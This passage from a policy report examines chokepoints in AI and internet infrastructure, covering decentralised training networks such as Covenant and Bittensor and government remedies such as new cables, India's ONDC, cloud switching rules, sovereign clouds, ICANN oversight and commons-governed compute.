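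They also simulated machines that responded late or not at all. The model learned as well as usual when 86% of updates arrived in time, but clearly worse when only 22% did. These results are encouraging, but the model was very small. Covenant-72B has about 1,800 times as many parameters. Toth and Oprisa also report running a 75.8-billion-parameter design across several machines, but they filled it with random numbers to measure its speed and did not train it.

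### How far decentralised training could grow

Epoch AI estimates that the compute in the largest decentralised runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts they will last that long, because it expects a shortage of willing participants before a shortage of bandwidth.

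Epoch AI concludes that decentralised training networks could grow by between 30 and 3,000 times, but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It bases this on two earlier projects. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4. Bitcoin's miners own about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money could build an AI network capable of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

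The Bitcoin comparison is the more optimistic of the two, but the weaker. Bitcoin's protocol pays miners in new coins whether or not anyone finds their calculations useful, and investors have kept those coins valuable for years. A network that gives away its finished model needs a similar source of money. Renting the chips used to train Covenant-72B would have cost about $1.6 million at Cruz's prices. A training run a thousand times larger would cost more than a billion dollars, unless chips became much cheaper.

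Large companies could use the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects from a single cloud operator that splits a run between its own data centres. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI sketches a 10-gigawatt run spread across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Such a run would help a company that could not get enough electricity at one site. Like Baran's grid of 324 stations, it could survive the loss of a site while one owner controlled all of them.

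Community training runs could still weaken rules that rely on finding large data centres. Kembery (2024) warned in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that smaller, open and decentralised models would be harder for regulators to see. The largest community run so far has used about a twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so it would have fallen below that threshold even in a single data centre.

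### Who controls a training network

Anyone with the right chips could apply to join Covenant's run, and some people sent useless work to collect the reward, a problem similar to email spam. Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to everyone in June 2025, but the system collapsed almost immediately under overload and attacks. The company later used machines it had chosen itself for Orion-100B. Prime Intellect and Nous Research also admitted only approved participants, and Pluralis uses a machine called an "authorizer" to control who may take part.

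Covenant filtered contributions with a program called Gauntlet, run by a validator. Gauntlet tests whether a participant's changes improve the model on a small sample of text. It also checks that the changes help more with the text assigned to that participant than with other text, which catches people who copy someone else's work. On average, about 24 participants submitted changes in each round and Gauntlet accepted changes from 17. Whoever runs the validator therefore has some power to exclude people, though the tests are automatic.

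The run depended on outside companies too. Participants shared their changes through Cloudflare's storage service instead of directly with each other. If Cloudflare had closed their accounts, the run would have stopped until they moved to another storage company, which probably wouldn't have taken long. Replacing the chips would have been much harder, because the software was built for Nvidia's B200s.

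Covenant paid participants through Bittensor, a blockchain with its own currency, TAO. Bittensor hosts many projects, called subnets, and issues new tokens to reward the people who work on them. Holders of TAO influence how much each subnet receives by exchanging TAO for that subnet's own token, according to BlockEden.xyz (2025). Anyone who can buy TAO can therefore gain some influence over which projects get money, but someone with a hundred times as much TAO can have far more influence.

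In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving the Bittensor network and called its governance "decentralization theatre". Upgrades to the network require approval from a group of three people, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare claimed that Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's founders, effectively controlled the three and had punished Covenant by suspending its rewards and selling its tokens. Bittensor's token, TAO, lost 15% of its value within two hours.

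Steeves replied that he could not suspend rewards, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of the Covenant subnets' tokens because the subnets were not running, and that his sales had affected their rewards just as anyone else's would. He said the sales amounted to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He did not respond to the claim about the three people who approve upgrades.

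Even if Steeves's account is completely accurate, it describes a founder who can reduce a project's income by selling its tokens, which takes large holdings but no special privilege. Steeves also proposed tying ownership of a subnet to tokens its team has locked up for a long period, so that investors would have warning before an owner left.

Covenant lost access to the network's rewards and to a community of people with suitable chips. But it could still use the model, which it had already published under a licence that lets anyone do so, and it said it would continue its work elsewhere.

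Steeves soon rebuilt Covenant's old subnet as a competition called Teutonic. Contestants download the best model so far, improve it privately and submit the result. A submission that predicts text better by a set margin becomes the new "king". Under the rules at launch, the king received all the subnet's rewards, according to TAO Daily. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that 203 of the 2,163 challenges between June and August 2026 succeeded. The winning model scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, with about an eighth as many parameters.

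Teutonic avoids the bandwidth problem because contestants train alone. But no contestant can train a model too large for their own machines. The winner-takes-all reward also favours people who can afford many failed attempts, much as Ethereum's block auction favours the best-equipped builders. Steeves has said that Teutonic will train a model with a trillion parameters. Its next model, with 110 billion, still had random weights when greyAll published *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* in August.

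### When models would stop being a chokepoint

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible futures for the AI market, which depend on how interchangeable models become and how much a competitive one costs to build. The last column of the table is based on whether customers could find a substitute.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Would models be a chokepoint? |
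|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | No |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Only if the few producers acted together, or one government could direct them all |
| Specialized Frontiers | General-purpose ones mostly are | Low | In some specialised fields |
| Big AI | No | High | Yes |

Generic AI resembles the market for off-patent medicines, in which many companies sell much the same product. In Brent Crude AI, models are as alike as barrels of oil, but only a few very large companies can afford to produce them. In Specialized Frontiers, companies hold lasting leads in particular fields where their private data gives them an advantage. Gahntz notes that only Big AI would justify the very high valuations of the leading AI developers.

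The small gap between open and closed models is some evidence that models are becoming interchangeable. But closed models still earn nearly all the revenue, and building a leading model remains very expensive. The market of late 2026 is therefore somewhere between Big AI and Brent Crude AI.

Open weights push the market towards interchangeable models, an effect already visible in what users can download. Decentralised training could lower the cost of entry if it let many small investors share the expense, but it is much less developed. Its best collaborative model matched one that Meta had released more than two years earlier.

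In all four scenarios, Gahntz expects the suppliers of chips and computing power to win, which fits Christensen's rule. Cheap, interchangeable models would give customers more choice of developer, but they would probably also lead people to use AI more, which would increase demand for chips.

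## Ways to weaken, bypass or govern a chokepoint

Companies and volunteers can use open-weight models and pooled training to depend less on a dominant supplier. Governments have more options, because they can pay for infrastructure and pass laws. Ortiz Freuler sorts governments' responses to the internet's chokepoints into six strategies. The table gives an example of each, and its last two columns are based on how those examples turned out.

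| Strategy | Example | Who holds power afterwards | Where dependence remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new route | A cable between Brazil and Europe | The cable's owners and the states at each end | The American services that store the data |
| Add a neutralising layer | India's open commerce network | The body that admits members | Delivery, and the most popular apps |
| Break up the node | EU rules that opened the iPhone to rival app stores | The regulator, and to some extent the rival stores | Apple's check on every app |
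| Diversify its governance | ICANN | A board with many constituencies | The root of the domain name system |
| Seize it | US surveillance at cable landing points | The state that seized it | The same place as before |
| Create smaller local nodes | Laws that keep data in the country | The local government | The foreign firms that run the servers |

Seizing a chokepoint helps only the government that does it, and can make everyone less safe. Ortiz Freuler cites Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that broke into the systems American phone companies had built to give US investigators access. The Dutch government has a policy against creating such access, partly because of this risk.

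### A new cable between Brazil and Europe

Brazil sped up work on the EllaLink cable after the Snowden leak. The company behind the cable began in 2012 as a partnership between Spain's IslaLink and Telebras, Brazil's state telecoms firm. The European Commission paid part of the cost, according to Data Center Knowledge's *First Submarine Cable Between Europe and South America Goes Live*. The route runs 5,700 miles from Brazil to Portugal and continues overland to Madrid.

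The cable cut the delay between the two continents from more than 100 milliseconds to about 60, according to DE-CIX's *Low latency connection between Brazil and Southern Europe* (2022). Equinix (2022), whose data centres house the ends of the cable, also promotes it as a faster route. Both companies sell connections to the cable, and their accounts show that the route exists but don't show how much traffic uses it.

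Each network chooses its own routes, so a new cable can slow some traffic. In *Unintended consequences*, Fanou, Huffaker and colleagues traced the paths of test messages before and after a different cable linked Angola to Brazil. Delays fell between South American networks and every African country they measured. But some messages within Africa took longer, because networks sent them to Europe and South America, then back across the new cable. The Angolan operator fixed most of these detours after the researchers reported them. A similar test could measure how much Brazilian traffic now avoids the American coast.

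EllaLink also doesn't change who controls data once it arrives. If a Brazilian writes to a Portuguese friend and both use Gmail, Google holds the messages wherever the cable runs, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand them even if Google stores them abroad. Ortiz Freuler notes that American platforms became more dominant in content and storage over the same period, so the United States may have lost some control over cables but gained control over the data they carry. The United States may also have a legal claim over Equinix, the American company that houses the cable's ends in Brazil, Portugal and Spain.

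The cable still gives South America a spare route and makes it harder for the United States to collect the region's traffic in bulk on the US coast, though Brazil and Europe waited nine years for these benefits.

### India's open network for commerce

Amazon and Flipkart together control more than 70% of Indian e-commerce, according to Ortiz Freuler. A marketplace like theirs finds the seller, takes the payment, arranges delivery and keeps the ratings. In 2022 India launched the Open Network for Digital Commerce (ONDC), an open standard that lets separate companies do these jobs. A shopper searches in one app, which sends the request to the apps that represent sellers and shows their offers. Delivery companies can then compete to carry the order. A shop that lists its goods once can sell through every connected shopping app.

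ONDC, India's open commerce network, grew from about 200,000 transactions in the year to March 2023 to 218 million in the year to March 2026 (Calviño, 2026, *ONDC passes 500 million transactions as India's open commerce network scales*). Much of that growth came from outside retail. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reports that monthly retail orders fell from 6.5 million in October 2024 to 4.3 million in April 2025, while total orders reached 16.1 million. Retail's share of orders therefore fell from 47% to 27% in six months.

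Subsidy cuts probably explain part of the fall. By late 2024 ONDC had cut its cap on incentives for each app by roughly 90%, to 3 million rupees (about $35,000) a month. Business Standard reports that apps had been using the money for steep discounts and that users drifted away when the discounts ended. A former senior ONDC executive told ThePrint that the cut did not cause the decline. The timing fits Business Standard's account better, but PhonePe's grocery app, Pincode, also left the network in 2024 to deal with shops directly.

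Users who stayed seem happier. In a survey reported in Business Today's *Survey flags ONDC growing pains* (2025), 62% said they got better value on ONDC than elsewhere, up from 31% a year earlier, and complaints about customer service fell from 44% to 35%. The figures may have improved partly because dissatisfied users left.

ONDC has done much better in public transport. By September 2026 it was handling more than 500,000 metro and bus journeys a day, around 30% of India's online public transport transactions, according to Orissa Diary's *Delhi CM highlights ONDC-enabled metro, bus ticketing* (2026). That is about 15 million journeys a month, compared with an average of 18 million transactions a month across the whole network in the year to March.

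ONDC has grown fastest where it had little to bypass. Metro tickets suit an open network because they need no warehouses, couriers or returns desks, but metro operators did not depend on Amazon or Flipkart before ONDC. Its best reported result against the large platforms was in food delivery, where a 2024 study by network members put its market share at 18% in Bengaluru but only 3% nationally, according to IndBiz's *ONDC hits new milestone with 12 million orders in July*.

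Small delivery firms have gained business on ONDC. ONDC's *Building Bharat's Digital Commerce Infrastructure* reports that regional and local fleets now carry 35% of the delivery orders completed on the network. Business Standard's *ONDC takes on quick commerce with NearU* (2026) describes a pilot planned for Delhi in December 2026 that will use neighbourhood shops to deliver mobile phones within four hours, without the dedicated warehouses that fast-delivery companies rely on. If shoppers are mainly paying for the speed those warehouses allow, an open standard for listing goods will not be enough to weaken those companies' control.

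ONDC has itself become a gatekeeper, because the non-profit company that runs it decides who may join. It also has its own shopping app, DigiHaat, which competes with its members' apps. In June 2026 Uber, which already made deliveries through the network, bought a stake in the company, according to IANS's *Leverage open digital networks to transform retail, distribution ecosystems* (2026). None of this shows that ONDC has favoured anyone, but if it did, Indian shops would have replaced one dependence with another.

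India's payment system, UPI, is a successful network of this kind. It lets customers of 731 banks pay one another from any participating app, and carried 85% of the country's digital payments by volume in the year to March 2026, according to PIB, the government's press bureau. That came to 242 billion payments, about 1,100 for every ONDC transaction. Yet two apps, PhonePe and Google Pay, handled about 80% of UPI payments in 2025. In 2020 the system's operator announced a 30% limit on any one app's share, but it has repeatedly postponed enforcing it. Users can change apps in minutes, so neither company has as much power over payers as a card network has over shops.

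### Making it easier to leave

A cheaper remedy is to leave the dominant firm in place and make it easier to replace. Nottingham recommends that standards bodies write standards for the features that lock people in, such as contact lists on a social network.

RFC 9518 also gives two rules for intermediaries. A third party should enter a communication only if someone at one end chooses to involve it, and it should see and control no more than its job requires. On the early web, network operators could break both rules by inserting machines that read and altered pages without the reader or the website knowing. Encrypted web connections largely ended this. Encryption also makes it harder for an operator to block particular messages, although it can still block everything.

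Because standards are voluntary, Nottingham suggests pairing them with laws that require large firms to connect with others. The EU's Digital Markets Act does this for messaging. WhatsApp began opening to other chat services in Europe in November 2025, but only two small services, BirdyChat and Haiku, joined at the start. Signal and Threema had declined because they feared for their users' privacy. A duty to connect gives rivals an option, but the best-known ones may not want it, and WhatsApp still sets many of the technical terms.

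The EU's Data Act applies the same idea to cloud services. Since September 2025, customers have been able to leave a cloud operator with at most two months' notice. The operator then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can justify the delay. It may charge no more than its own costs for the move, and nothing from 12 January 2027. It can still charge a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, and it does not have to rebuild the customer's software on a rival's system.

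Those exceptions matter because moving data is usually a small part of the cost of switching clouds. At five cents per gigabyte, taking a petabyte (a million gigabytes) out of a cloud costs $50,000. If ten engineers who each cost $200,000 a year need six months to rewrite the software that uses the data, their work costs $1 million. Abolishing the transfer fee would then save the customer less than 5% of the total.

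The UK's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers switched providers each year. Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure. The inquiry blamed transfer fees, technical differences between clouds, and Microsoft's practice of charging more for some of its software when customers ran it on a rival's cloud. It recommended that the authority consider using newer powers that would let it set rules for each company individually.

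By the spring of 2024, Google, Amazon and Microsoft had all dropped their fees for customers who leave completely. Switching should have risen sharply if those fees had been the main obstacle, but the inquiry found no sign that it did. Low switching can also mean that customers are content, and a market with little switching can still be competitive if suppliers fight hard for new business.

Some companies leave their cloud provider. The software firm 37signals moved its applications from Amazon to its own servers, and said in 2024 that this had cut its annual cloud bill from $3.2 million to $1.3 million. It had steady demand and experienced engineers, which made the move easier than it would be for most customers.

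Switching rules cost governments little and leave more power with customers. They help least when all the alternatives share a weakness. For example, a European business that moves from Amazon to Google is still exposed to American sanctions. Nottingham accepts that easy switching may discourage firms from adopting a standard, but argues that they can specialise elsewhere in the chain. By Christensen's rule, the next chokepoint may form where they specialise.

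### Local data and sovereign clouds

Many governments have tried to regain control by keeping data within their borders. Of 143 countries in a study that Ortiz Freuler cites, 80% let personal data move abroad freely in 2000, but only 22% did in 2022. Officials can inspect or seize a local server. Local storage therefore protects people from foreign governments more than from their own, and the CLOUD Act limits even that protection when an American company holds the data.

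Cloud operators now sell "sovereign" services that promise more. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a review for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, sorts the main ones into three types. The last column of the table covers what would happen if the United States ordered the American supplier to stop serving the customer.

| Type | Who runs it | What the order could do |
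|---|---|---|
| An ordinary cloud with extra controls | The American company | Close the account |
| A partner-run cloud | A local company using American software | End updates and technical support |
| A disconnected cloud | Vetted local staff, on isolated machines | End updates and spare parts |

Microsoft's service of the first type lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so Microsoft cannot read their stored data. But it can still close their accounts. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend services in Europe, but Meinhardt and colleagues take such promises as an admission that the legal exposure remains.

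In France, the defence company Thales owns most of S3NS, which runs a cloud on Google's technology, and Orange and Capgemini run Bleu, a cloud that uses Microsoft's. These arrangements are a much better defence against a sudden cut-off because the people who operate the machines are subject to French law. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud has separate infrastructure and staff who live in the EU, but it is less well protected because Amazon owns all of it.

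A partner-run cloud could keep working for a while without its American supplier, which might give customers months instead of hours to move, but security flaws would build up if updates stopped. The International Criminal Court's software switch showed that extra time can make losing a supplier an inconvenience rather than a crisis. These services also cost more to run than ordinary clouds, and customers with little reason to fear sanctions may reasonably decide not to pay for them.

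### National AI compute

Governments are also buying their own AI data centres. Nvidia sells complete "AI factories" that include chips, networking and software, and says they can be ready in as little as 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found these factories in 25 countries by June 2026, often run by the national telephone company. Sales to such projects reportedly bring Nvidia about $30 billion, or 14% of its revenue.

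A local operator can decide who uses the machines, which gives researchers and small firms access they often lacked. But the country then depends on Nvidia's software as well as its chips, and needs American permission for many purchases. US export controls on Nvidia's chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

OpenAI offers governments local access to its models instead of ownership. By June 2026 it had 18 such projects, about half of them linked to its data-centre programme, Stargate. The company itself chose to shelve the British part of Stargate, so a partner can lose planned capacity without any government ordering it.

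Smaller suppliers give countries more choice, but Meinhardt and colleagues found that all those they reviewed still relied on some foreign technology. Sovereign Australia AI, for example, uses Nvidia's chips. They conclude that these services more often rearrange dependence than remove it, and advise governments to accept some dependence and aim for more choice. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the researchers consults for Google. The finding is unflattering to those companies, which makes it more credible, but the advice suits their interests.

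In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare these deals to the concessions that gave American and British oil companies control over Middle Eastern oilfields in the 20th century. They warn that suppliers may define sovereignty to suit themselves, and recommend measuring how much technology and skill a deal transfers to the buyer.

They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, since oil companies came to extract a resource and AI companies come to sell one. Some AI deals also involve extraction, though, such as Iceland giving OpenAI language data in return for access to its models. The comparison also fails if a government later wants to seize the infrastructure. A state that nationalised an oilfield could sell the oil for decades, whereas a state that seized a data centre would own chips that become outdated within a few years, and the supplier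 could refuse to replace them.

### Sharing control of a centre that has to exist

Some functions need a centre, so it matters who oversees it. The root of the domain name system is the main example. The US Department of Commerce gave ICANN its role in 1998 but kept the formal authority to approve changes to the root. It gave up that authority in 2016, three years after the Snowden leaks damaged trust in American oversight. ICANN now has a 16-member board and takes advice from a committee representing more than 170 governments.

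The arrangement faced a serious test in 2022 when, after Russia's invasion, Ukraine asked ICANN to remove Russia's domain endings from the root. ICANN refused within days, saying its job was to keep the internet working and it could not take sides. A body answerable to a single government that was at war with Russia or allied with Ukraine would have found it harder to refuse on those grounds.

ICANN is still a California non-profit, so American law applies to it. In 2020 it blocked the sale of the .org registry to a private equity firm, two weeks after California's attorney general urged it to do so. Many charities welcomed the result, but it showed that one American state could influence a global body. Changing who oversees the root also left .com's American operator subject to US seizure orders.

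Nottingham warns that this kind of governance suits only very limited functions, takes a lot of work and is open to capture by the companies it oversees. The DNS root is an unusually easy case because it is a small file that anyone can copy, and one user's lookup doesn't leave less for others. A similar board for advanced chips would have to decide who goes without them, and would need power over factories owned by TSMC's shareholders on territory that China claims.

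### A duty to serve everyone

A law can instead leave a chokepoint in private hands but bar its owner from favouring some customers over others. A common carrier, such as a traditional telephone company, must serve any customer on fair and equal terms. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) proposes a similar duty for companies that control computing power, AI models and distribution, with an expert agency to enforce it.

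The proposal draws on the US Telecommunications Act of 1996, which pushed established phone companies to open their networks to rivals. The regulator took more than 100 actions to implement the law. Brookings acknowledges that "scale won" anyway, as mergers rebuilt much of the old AT&T and left a few large cable companies, and it blames a lack of lasting vigilance. Another explanation is that large networks are cheaper to run, and equal access does not change that. Equal access can reduce the harm a monopoly does, but it seldom ends the monopoly.

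Equal treatment is also hard to define during a shortage. Suppose Google has 100,000 new accelerators, its own lab wants 80,000 and Anthropic wants 60,000. A regulator could divide them in proportion to what each asked for, but then both would ask for more. It could auction them, but Google would be paying itself. A first-come queue would reward whoever applied earliest, an incentive that has already led to duplicate applications for grid connections. Under any rule, the regulator would have to inspect Google's internal decisions, and Google might build less if it had to share with a rival.

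This duty would still help against the quiet favouritism that long-term cloud contracts do not prevent. It would do much less to restrain governments. Brookings would make access subject to national security and safety protections, so the American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies could continue unchanged. A duty to serve everyone can also deepen dependence, as the European Commission's ruling on SWIFT did.

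### Computing power as a commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed together for generations, without private owners or state control. She found eight features that the lasting ones tended to share. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies them to AI. For a computing cluster that several universities share, they might look like this:

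| Ostrom's principle | In a shared cluster |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | A fixed list of members and machines |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Heavier users contribute more money or work |
| Collective choice | Members can change how the cluster allocates time |
| Monitoring | Members, or staff who answer to them, track use |
| Graduated sanctions | A warning for a first offence, suspension for repeated ones |
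| Conflict resolution | A quick, cheap hearing for disputes |
| The right to organise | The state lets members set their own rules |
| Nested layers | Local clusters govern themselves within a larger body |

Existing public programmes meet only some of these conditions. The US National AI Research Resource would give researchers access to publicly funded machines, and Garrido-Merchán rates it well on monitoring. But officials decide who qualifies and how much time they get, so it falls short on collective choice. The EU's EuroHPC programme, which has offered supercomputers for AI training since 2024, is the best example of nested layers because national centres operate within a European body, but its users don't govern it either. These ratings are based on reading how the programmes are set up and don't show whether user control would produce better research.

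Computing power is in some ways easier to share than fish stocks, because it is easy to measure and to withhold from someone who breaks the rules. Members of a shared cluster would decide how to allocate it, so no cloud operator could favour its own lab. Large members might still dominate the votes, and a group of universities would struggle to pay for a cluster the size of OpenAI's.

Garrido-Merchán argues that sharing chips to train a model spreads the work but not the power if the commons then lets someone keep the model's parameters private. Members could agree in advance to publish the model, though a company contributing most of the money might refuse.

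Unlike a well-managed fishery, a cluster does not restock itself, so its members must buy new accelerators every few years, mostly from the same suppliers and with the same US government permission as everyone else.
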